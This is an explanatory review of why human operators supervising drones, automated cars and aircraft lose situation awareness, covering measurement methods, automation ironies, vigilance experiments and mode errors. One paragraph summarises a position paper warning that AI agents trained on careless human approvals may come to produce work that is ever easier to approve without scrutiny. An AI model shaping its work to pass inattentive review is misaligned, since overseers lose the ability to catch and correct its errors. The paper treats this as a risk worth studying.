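# Situation awareness in remote operation: why people supervising autonomous vehicles lose track of what the machine is doing

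## What a remote operator has to keep track of, and how awareness is measured

A remote operator supervises, advises or controls a vehicle without being in it. The vehicle may be a drone (an unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV), a car, a ship or a ground robot, and it usually does much of the work itself. An automated car on a public road very likely still has a human involved in running it, as Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) observed in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, and large companies such as Waymo still rely on remote operators.

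Remote supervision works only if operators know what the vehicle is doing, and why, when they have to help, and often they don't. This problem is older than driverless cars. It also affects airline pilots and nuclear plant crews, and much of the evidence comes from them. Remote operators are also physically separated from the vehicle and may have to supervise several at once. Some commercial plans would have one operator supervise more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026). The review rejects the assumption that a remote operator can simply replace the standby driver inside the vehicle.

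### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

The operator needs to perceive what matters in a situation, understand what it means, and anticipate what will happen next. Together, these are usually called situation awareness. The definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, whose *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) treats the three parts as levels, each depending on the one below.

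Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line on automatic, flying away from its base, while an operator watches from an office. The screen shows its airspeed (15 metres per second), its speed over the ground (20 metres per second), its distance from base (9 kilometres) and its remaining battery (20 minutes of flight). Noticing these figures is perception, level 1. Comprehension, level 2, means combining them. The drone has a tailwind of 5 metres per second, which will be a headwind on the way back, so it will return at 10 metres per second and take 15 minutes, twice as long as the trip out. Projection, level 3, means working out what will happen next. The drone will follow the line for another 3 kilometres to its end, which will take two and a half minutes, but it must turn round within about a minute and 40 seconds to reach base. An operator who reads every number correctly but doesn't work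 this out will lose the drone. Endsley makes the same point about power plants, where a novice may take in as much information as an expert but understand far less of it.

Situation awareness takes time to build, because operators have to watch for a while to see trends, and it covers only what matters to their current goals. It also depends on long-term memory, which holds the operator's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves. An experienced operator can use this model to recognise a situation and predict its course almost at once, while a novice has to reason it out step by step.

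Endsley's gravest example is the warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down a commercial airliner. The crew mistook it for a hostile aircraft, based on confusing identification signals and without correct information about its changes in altitude. The error was in the identification, not in their rule for hostile aircraft, which was to warn them off and fire if they ignored the warning. Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything, but the field still uses its vocabulary. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews, all of which refer to Endsley's three levels.

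### Supervising, and three remote jobs

Many remote operators practise supervisory control, which means they set goals for an automatic system and watch it carry them out instead of controlling it by hand. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing this work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the power-line flight, the operator would draw the route, load it into the drone, watch the flight, turn the drone back early if the battery runs low, and plan a shorter leg next time.

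How much of this falls to the person depends on the level of automation. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale on which the computer gives no help at step 1. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, at step 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator. Chen and colleagues point out that monitoring is then purely a vigilance task, in which a person waits for something that hardly ever happens. Endsley argued that the need for awareness may well grow as automation increases, because somebody must still oversee the system and take over from it, and a person who no longer works actively with the information is less likely to keep up with it.

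Remote operation of road vehicles takes several forms, which require operators to know different things. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle from a distance, and needs the same second-by-second information as any driver, such as lane position, closing speeds and whether a cyclist is about to pull out. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself while the operator responds to its requests for help or suggests a manoeuvre. Exact lane position matters less to this operator, who needs to understand why the car has stopped, how its software has classified the scene (for example, whether it has mistaken a cloud of exhaust for a solid object) and how the car will act on the response.

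Remote monitoring means watching one or more self-operating vehicles and stepping in when needed. The operator needs to know a little about each vehicle, enough to tell which are in trouble or soon will be. An operator who divided attention equally among 30 vehicles would have two seconds per minute for each. Someone monitoring a fleet may also have to drive one of its cars a moment later, and a good overview of the fleet includes almost nothing about the gap in the traffic ahead of that car.

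### Three ways of not knowing

When operators "did not know what the machine was doing," the causes can be quite different. For example, an operator may start a watch with an accurate picture of the flight, but after an uneventful hour their attention drifts and the picture goes out of date.

An operator may also have no awareness of the situation to begin with. When a car stops at a junction and calls a control centre, the person who answers has not seen the street, the last minute of the journey or the cause of the stop, and has to work out what is happening while traffic waits behind the car. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Scholtz and colleagues reported in 2004, remote operators took about 29 seconds to get their bearings when they were told in the request for help that the vehicle's plan had failed, and 162 seconds on average when they were given no cause.

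A mistaken idea of how the machine works is harder to spot, because the operator may be alert and may have watched from the start. For example, an operator might believe that a drone flies straight home when it loses its radio link, when this model first climbs to a preset height. That operator can read every indication correctly and still wrongly predict what the drone will do. Such errors often concern modes, the different ways an automatic system can behave. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do in that mode.

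It helps to keep these problems separate when reading the evidence. An experiment on boredom is relevant to fading awareness, but much less relevant to an operator who joined ten seconds ago. Rest breaks will not correct an operator's false belief about what a drone does when it loses its link.

### What distance takes away

A driver in the car notices a good deal without effort, such as feeling braking, a skid or a rough surface, and hearing a siren or a change in the engine. A remote operator may feel none of the motion and hear little of the sound, and hears the control room instead.

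Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that pilots use their peripheral vision to notice how fast the airspeed is changing, or what the other pilot is doing, and then turn to look. A camera shows nothing outside its frame, and an operator watching a bank of monitors has to piece the surroundings together.

Remote operation also delays feedback. A driver in the vehicle sees the view ahead change as soon as they turn the wheel. A remote operator's command has to travel to the vehicle and the picture has to travel back, so the operator steers by a scene that is already slightly old. Simulator studies have tried to measure how much this impairs driving. Remote operators can also lose track of which way the camera is pointing, whereas people sitting in a vehicle know which way their own head is turned. Yanco and Drury described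 an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left for a better look and forgot to centre it again. Thinking the camera faced forward, the operator drove the robot into the crowd.

Remote operators get other information that partly makes up for what they lose. They may have laser ranging, views from every side, a map, and reports from other vehicles, none of which an ordinary driver has. But they have to read all of this, and they must also read on a screen about a skid that a driver would feel. The extra workload may itself reduce situation awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose.

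### Measuring what somebody knows

Researchers can't observe an operator's awareness directly, so they have to infer it. Moens and colleagues counted 38 different tools for doing this, most of which have little evidence to support them.

The best-supported measure is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Endsley described it in a 1995 conference paper, printed in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator where the other aircraft are, what they mean for the mission and what they will do next. The computer records the true state, so each answer can be scored as right or wrong within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles an hour for ground speed. The timing must be unpredictable and the questions must cover everything the operator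 ought to know, or operators will attend to whatever is being tested. Endsley advised against a freeze in the first three to five minutes, while operators are still building a picture of the situation.

The freezes, or just the expectation of them, might change how people behave. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the others, they knew one might happen, and it did in half of those. Neither kills nor losses differed significantly between the conditions, which is reassuring, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect.

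SAGAT's wider record is good. Moens and colleagues report that it detected a difference predicted by theory in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. Both figures come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who invented SAGAT and so has an interest in the result. But real traffic cannot be paused, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* warns that the interruptions make SAGAT hard to use there. Blanking the screens also favours information that people hold in memory. An operator who does not remember the battery level, because it can always be checked at a glance, is scored as unaware of it. An alternative technique, SPAM, leaves the displays on and times the answers while the task continues, but it detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or changed workload.

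It is far cheaper to ask operators how aware they felt. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is a questionnaire that R. M. Taylor developed at Farnborough in England from the way aircrew themselves talked about flying. In its short form operators rate three things: the demand that the situation made on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had to give (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). Taylor's paper in Garland and Endsley's volume combines them as

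SA = U − (D − S)

With ratings of 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply, the score is 3. If the same person concentrates harder and supply rises to 6, the score rises to 5, although understanding is unchanged. Critics object that the score mixes awareness with workload. Taylor replied that attention belongs in any working definition of awareness, and reported that the score accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance.

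A more serious weakness is that people cannot rate what they failed to notice. The operator who missed the tailwind may report excellent understanding. Bell and Waag, in the same proceedings, collected ratings of 238 F-15 pilots using a different scale from SART. Supervisors and fellow pilots agreed closely about who had good situation awareness, with correlations of around 0.9, but the pilots' self-ratings correlated with those judgements at only 0.45 to 0.57. Most comparisons of SART with question-based measures find no significant correlation, and Moens and colleagues cite Endsley's explanation that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. After a good result, people can also remember being better informed than they were.

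Task performance is a weak measure of awareness, because operators who know what is going on tend to do only a little better. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance, so one accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Performance is especially misleading under automation, because while the drone flies itself well, the results are good whether or not anybody is paying attention. An experimenter can get round this by staging an event that only an aware operator would deal with. Mumaw and Billman think that the right control action at such a moment may be the best evidence of awareness.

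Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting anyone. It records how long an operator looked at each display, in what order, and how long a display went without a glance. It misses whatever people learn by ear, as *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* points out, and whatever they catch at the edge of vision. More fundamentally, Mumaw and Billman argue that a recorded glance shows neither attention nor understanding. Pilots' minds wander to holidays and family while they look at the instruments. People concentrating on one thing can also look straight at another without seeing it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the viewers of a video failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

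Looking at the right display may not be enough to catch a problem. Mumaw and Billman cite a simulator study in which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put a Boeing 747-400 into a mode during cruise that would keep it from beginning its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots got the aircraft into the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why. A researcher relying only on eye-tracking data would have concluded that those nine pilots were monitoring well.

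If eye tracking shows that an operator never looked at an indication, the operator probably didn't know about it, unless they noticed it in peripheral vision, but a look is only weak evidence that they did know. Mumaw and Billman would keep the eye tracker and also record what operators do and what they say aloud as they work, and ask them to explain how each mode behaves.

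## Why handing over control should weaken understanding: the proposed explanations

Most explanations of why supervisors lose track go back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and other process industries. Bainbridge argued that once engineers have automated a process, people are left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, but they usually include two major tasks, checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

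### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge first considers the manual skill needed to take over. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. Operators who are out of practice also find it harder to interpret the plant's response. If the temperature won't settle, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

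Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that a working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. She suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same worry applies to remote driving, because an operator may have driven for 20 years without ever steering a car by video link.

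Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that they keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have worked out from the readings, rather than the raw readings. This takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds can act only on minimal information.

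Losing skill and losing a current picture of the situation should affect takeovers differently. If the operator has lost skill, takeovers will get worse as months pass without manual control, and simulator practice will help. If the operator lacks a current picture, practice the week before will help little, but an extra minute to look around may help a lot.

Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

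A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and that judgement is of doubtful value if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe how the Patriot air-defence system, in its automatic mode, gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch. That was too short to rule out a false radar target or to find out by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which Cummings and colleagues blame at least partly on a poor understanding of what human supervisors can do.

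In a plant with frequent alarms, operators regularly practise thinking about the process and controlling it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley made a similar point about awareness, which she called the automation conundrum. She argued that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. Bainbridge ran no experiments for her paper and based her argument on other people's studies of skill, memory and vigilance.

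### Autopilots that keep quiet

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that people who supervise automation fall behind, but he blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. An autopilot corrects for a growing problem without alerting the crew, so they have missed the build-up by the time the autopilot can no longer compensate.

This happened to a China Airlines 747 in 1985. Its outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot held it straight. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Another crew was luckier because their flight engineer saw the level falling in a fuel tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines, and mentioned it. The captain noticed only then that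 the control wheel had turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from one wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance without the crew noticing.

Norman then imagines a captain who hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is still not flying, but the first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and wonder why. On this view, talking keeps crews in the loop, and an autopilot that made similar remarks would do the same.

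In Norman's remaining case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had said the approach was too low, and the captain, who rarely answered such calls, did not answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead. Norman concludes that silence causes the harm, whether a machine or a person is silent. But the case also weakens his thought experiment, because a human colleague cannot be relied on to speak up or to act. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

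Norman also concedes that the crews had the information they needed. The autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen it turn. In an informal rerun of the fuel leak that Norman took part in at a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the report of the original incident. Norman therefore thinks feedback must not only show the data but also draw attention to a trend at the right moment, without nagging, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build this. Adding more alarms would not solve the problem. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Cummings and colleagues describe it, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time, yet nothing indicated that a relief valve had stuck open.

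Norman says designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A remote operator may get even less feedback than those crews did. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, give the example of ice building up on a drone. A pilot flying by hand may feel the handling change, but an operator using an autopilot may not find out about the ice.

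If Norman is right, better feedback should keep operators aware even if they get no more manual practice, and removing the automation should not help a crew that doesn't talk. But better feedback would not restore skills lost through lack of practice. Bainbridge also worried about automation that hides a developing fault, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. However, she was concerned that operators may learn less about how the plant works if a screen presents its state so well that they can take it in without thinking.

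### From doing to watching

Endsley groups several of these causes under the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over a task from automation. Kaber and Endsley (1997) apply the term broadly, to people who only watch for a critical event, decide whether to step in, or accept and reject a computer's actions.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) propose three ways automation might erode awareness. Operators may check less because they tire of watching or trust the system too much, they may get different or poorer feedback, or they may shift from working actively with information to receiving it passively. Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people's level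 of control over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

Passivity may weaken understanding even when the screens are the same, because a passive operator can skip the thinking that connects the information on them. In the earlier example of the drone inspecting a power line, an operator planning the flight has to combine the wind, the distance and the battery to decide where to turn round. An operator who only approves the computer's turning point can do so without combining them. This fits memory research by Fergus Craik, cited by Bainbridge, showing that the more people process something for its meaning, the better they remember it.

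If this explanation is right, an alert operator with excellent displays should still fall behind when the job is only to approve decisions, and should do better when the operator makes some of them. Norman's account, by contrast, implies that better feedback should be enough. This explanation also depends on watching being passive, whereas observers in nuclear control rooms have described it as active problem-solving.

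*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the out-of-the-loop account to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and running code, with little direction. It is a position paper that draws on other people's work and reports no new experiment. According to that work, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users who face constant requests for approval say they stop paying attention to them. These findings resemble the out-of-the-loop problem, but some of the evidence is self-report, and one cited study of brain activity concerns writing essays with a language model, not supervising one. Mitchell and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight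 needs, and that developers who train agents on careless approvals may end up with agents whose work is ever easier to approve carelessly. They present this feedback loop as a risk and do not measure it.

### Why a reliable vehicle gets fewer glances

People often call the failure to check a machine complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports, defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2021). This definition describes an attitude but gives no way to judge how much checking would have been enough. Judging that requires a theory of where people look and how often.

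The best-known one is the SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed from work on pilots' eye movements. In its simplest form it is a sum:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the likelihood that a person will attend to an area, such as one display. S is salience, how much the area stands out. EF is the effort of looking there, which has a minus sign because it makes looking less likely. EX is expectancy, how often the person expects something new there, and V is the value of what they would learn. The lowercase letters are weights that set how much each factor counts.

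Suppose an operator divides attention between a drone's status display and a message screen, with each factor rated from 0 to 3 and all weights set to 1. The drone is new and often has trouble, so its display scores 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 3 for expectancy and 3 for value, for a total of 1 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 6. The message screen stands out more but matters less, so it scores 2 for salience and 2 for value. Its effort and expectancy scores are the same as the display's, so its total is 2 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If glances follow the scores, each screen gets half of them. At ten glances a minute, the operator looks at the drone's display every 12 seconds on average.

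After the drone has flown for months without a fault, the operator no longer expects to find one, although the display looks the same and a fault would matter just as much. Expectancy falls from 3 to 0, which lowers the drone's score from 6 to 3. The drone now gets a third of the glances, one every 18 seconds. The numbers are invented, but the drop in attention follows from the model even if the operator isn't tired, lazy or badly trained.

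A reliable vehicle's speed and position keep changing, but it rarely does anything surprising. An operator may therefore keep following the dot on the map while neglecting a mode indicator that hasn't changed for weeks. Operators will also check the view from a vehicle less often if it is two menus away than if it is always on the screen, because opening it takes effort.

The model also makes complacency harder to establish. An ideal observer would multiply expectancy, the chance of finding a piece of information, by the value of that information, rather than add the two. Such an observer would rightly look less often at a machine that hardly ever fails, and would sometimes miss a failure as a result. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't show complacency unless someone has worked out how often the operator should have looked. Experiments on complacency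 have not always worked this out.

In the SEEV model, neglect depends on the vehicle's record, not on the hours worked, so it should appear in the first minutes of a shift. An unexpected failure should make supervisors look more often again, at least for a while. A bright, sudden warning should attract attention even when nobody expects it. Norman took a similar view in a later essay about automated cars, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because supervisors learn to expect it to do its job. The model is less useful for explaining why people look but don't understand, like the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing.

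### Attention that fades during a watch

Other theories try to explain the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. These theories disagree about what declines in the person watching.

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard mental work because an observer must continuously compare what is on the screen with a remembered idea of what trouble looks like, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. If so, performance should decline more steeply when signals are harder to tell apart or come faster, observers should report strain, and rest should help. But mental resources can't be observed directly. If the only sign of depletion is that people miss more signals, the explanation is circular, so its supporters need separate evidence, such as workload ratings or changes in blood flow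 to the brain.

According to underload theories, by contrast, the operator has too little to do. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. An operator who has spent an hour on an easy watch would then have less attention to give when an emergency comes. This theory predicts that a moderate amount of extra work will improve performance, whereas the depletion theory would normally predict that it does harm.

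A third group of researchers emphasizes mind-wandering. In a 2015 version by David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek, people have as much capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but more of it goes to their own thoughts, because the mind drifts by default and the control needed to keep it on the task weakens with time. If so, stray thoughts should increase as detection falls, and a good reason to concentrate should restore some of the lost performance.

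Cummings and colleagues adapt the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which came from experiments on mice, to propose that performance is best at a moderate workload and worse when workload is lower or higher. The curve is appealing because it covers both boredom and overload. People supervising simulated missiles did markedly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, but that result is evidence only about overload. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the point of overload depends on the task, the automation, the pace, training and experience, and is hard to predict. If researchers can locate the peak only after seeing the results, they can fit the curve to almost any data.

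It matters which theory is right because each implies a different remedy. If watching depletes people, remote operators need shorter watches, but if the problem is that they have too little to do, they might be better off with another vehicle. Cummings and colleagues note that military operations often consist of long inactivity followed by bursts of intense work, so both problems could occur in a single shift.

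### Losing track of the mode

A rested, attentive and well-practiced operator can still be wrong about what the machine will do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods traced many such errors to the growing number of modes in automatic systems. They explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that a mode error in early devices usually meant taking an action that suited a different mode from the one the device was in, such as typing text into a program set to receive commands. The device did nothing until the user acted, and the mistake soon showed.

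A flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It can also switch modes by itself, either on reaching a set altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots therefore have to know how each mode behaves, which one is active and what could trigger the next. They can now make an error by doing nothing while the system carries out a long sequence of actions they did not intend.

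Sarter and Woods give the crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. The pilot put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realising it. In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft pitches down to hold its speed, and any altitude limits the crew have programmed have no effect. One of at least three ways to enter the mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous target. The pilot apparently did not know that the aircraft was already within 200 feet of that target. Sarter and Woods infer that he may not have been watching for a mode change because he did not expect one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

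They also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, using events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. During an aborted take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they failed to disconnect it. Only four managed the automation correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure. Some of the pilots who got it wrong could describe the mode settings accurately afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that the pilots had but did not apply when they needed it.

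Other pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate any mode to pursue it, then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. A human colleague would have understood the request. A remote operator could make the same mistake with a stopped car by drawing a path round an obstacle without giving the command to follow that path.

Sarter and Woods blame pilots' faulty mental models of the automation, and displays that leave pilots to work out what it is doing. Training, especially practice in using the modes, should help with the first problem, and better displays with the second. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, divides the problem by whether the operator is wrong about which mode is active, how the system behaves in it, or what it will do later. If either account is right, errors should cluster where modes change or interact, and in situations that operators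 seldom meet. They should not depend much on how long someone has been on watch. This is largely what Sarter and Woods found. Most of the trouble arose in unusual situations under time pressure, though they chose such situations for the test.

### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

All these accounts describe how people lose situation awareness, but some critics think the phrase itself explains nothing. John Flach warned in 1995 that it invites a circular argument. Losing situation awareness is given as the reason an operator responded wrongly, and the wrong response is then used as evidence that the operator had lost it.

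In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness and complacency folk models, everyday labels that sound like scientific causes. In their view, saying that a crew crashed because they lost situation awareness replaces one large, vague term (human error) with another, without breaking it down into anything an experiment could prove wrong. It is also a judgement made in hindsight, because investigators know which indication turned out to matter and fault the crew for not picking it out from everything else at the time.

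Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is a scientific concept supported by a large body of experiments. Researchers can compare what operators believe with the true state of the system before anything goes wrong. They can also separate awareness from action, since an operator may choose badly despite understanding the situation or choose well by luck. The concept also helps with diagnosis, because an operator who doesn't know what is happening needs different help from one who knows but has too much to do.

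The reply works for a simulation that is paused so that the operator can be asked where the drone is heading. It is much weaker for an accident report, where usually nobody measured what the crew knew, and "lost situation awareness" may be only a conclusion drawn from the crash. Even good measurements don't identify the cause. An operator who wrongly thinks the drone is about to turn for home may have stopped looking, looked without thinking, or misunderstood the mode. Sarter and Woods, who take the problem seriously, describe situation awareness as a "generic label" for a collection of mental processes, including controlling attention and managing workload.

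## Experiments on watching for rare events

Laboratory work on the vigilance decrement began with British aircrews who watched their radar for the faint blips of German submarines on long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

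### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved one step every second but occasionally skipped one, and participants had to report the skip. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

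People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not improve as the session went on. Those who took the break recovered completely. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours, although Shalev calls the decline drastic.

In another version, participants watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Only one call came, after an hour, and it urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came, so they could evidently still see the skips after an hour. Why they improved is less clear. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, credit the interruption, because Mackworth found that simply urging people to be attentive had no effect. He also told one group to expect more signals while an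 aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone, and that made no difference either.

### Which tasks produce a decline

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to estimate the usual decline in detection from 37 studies of simple visual signals. The results showed almost no pattern when plotted together against time. Hardly any of the researchers had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so Teichner took the best score from each study's first 30 minutes as its starting level and grouped the studies by that level. The average loss was then 10 percentage points, with half of it occurring within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

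Measuring the loss from the best score may exaggerate it, because the best of several variable scores will tend to be followed by lower ones even if nobody is getting worse. On the other hand, Teichner's average leaves out the task with the largest losses, in which a clock hand sweeps round continuously and the signal is a brief pause. In one such experiment, people watching for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds declined by roughly the usual amount, while people watching for shorter pauses did far worse. Teichner blamed eye fatigue from following the hand, but a pause of 0.2 seconds is also easy to miss during a glance away.

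When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer of the signals among them, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also reduces detection, because people can't rest between events.

Experiments with several displays gave contradictory results, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls perplexing. When Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Adams's results show that an operator whose performance holds steady for hours may have been missing signals since the start.

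### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer may fail to report a signal because they didn't see it, or because they noticed something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose a remote operator watches a fleet of cars and has to judge, each time one stops, whether it is stuck or just waiting in traffic. Reporting a stuck car is a hit, and reporting a waiting car as stuck is a false alarm. Stuck cars generally look more suspicious than waiting ones, but the two overlap. The theory represents them as two bell curves on a single scale of suspiciousness. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is how suspicious a stop must look before the operator reports it, measured from the point midway between the centres.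 With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

At the start of the shift, the operator reports 90 per cent of stuck cars and 10 per cent of waiting ones as stuck. Sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the criterion is 0, midway between the averages for waiting and stuck cars. An hour later, the operator reports 75 per cent of stuck cars and 3 per cent of waiting ones. Sensitivity is now z(0.75) − z(0.03) = 0.67 + 1.88 = 2.55, almost unchanged, but the criterion has risen to 0.60. The operator can still tell the two kinds of stop apart about as well as before, but now wants more evidence before reporting a car as stuck.

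The hit rate could have fallen to 75 per cent in other ways. An operator who became less sensitive but no more cautious would also have more false alarms. An operator who paid no attention for a sixth of the time, but was otherwise unchanged, would have a sixth fewer hits and a sixth fewer false alarms.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
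| More cautious | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Less sensitive | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Inattentive a sixth of the time | 75% | 8.3% | 2.06 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the formulas make the operator look less sensitive and more cautious than before, although neither is true. Such false results have made it very hard to settle the argument about what declines during a watch.

Klein and Feltmate trace the argument over whether observers become more cautious or less sensitive to signals back to 1963. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more cautious during a watch, although hits did not decline in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, also in 1963, had observers watch for pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity itself fell. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the later experiments in 1977 and sided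 mostly with Broadbent. Observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, which often accounted for the whole decline in hits. When sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

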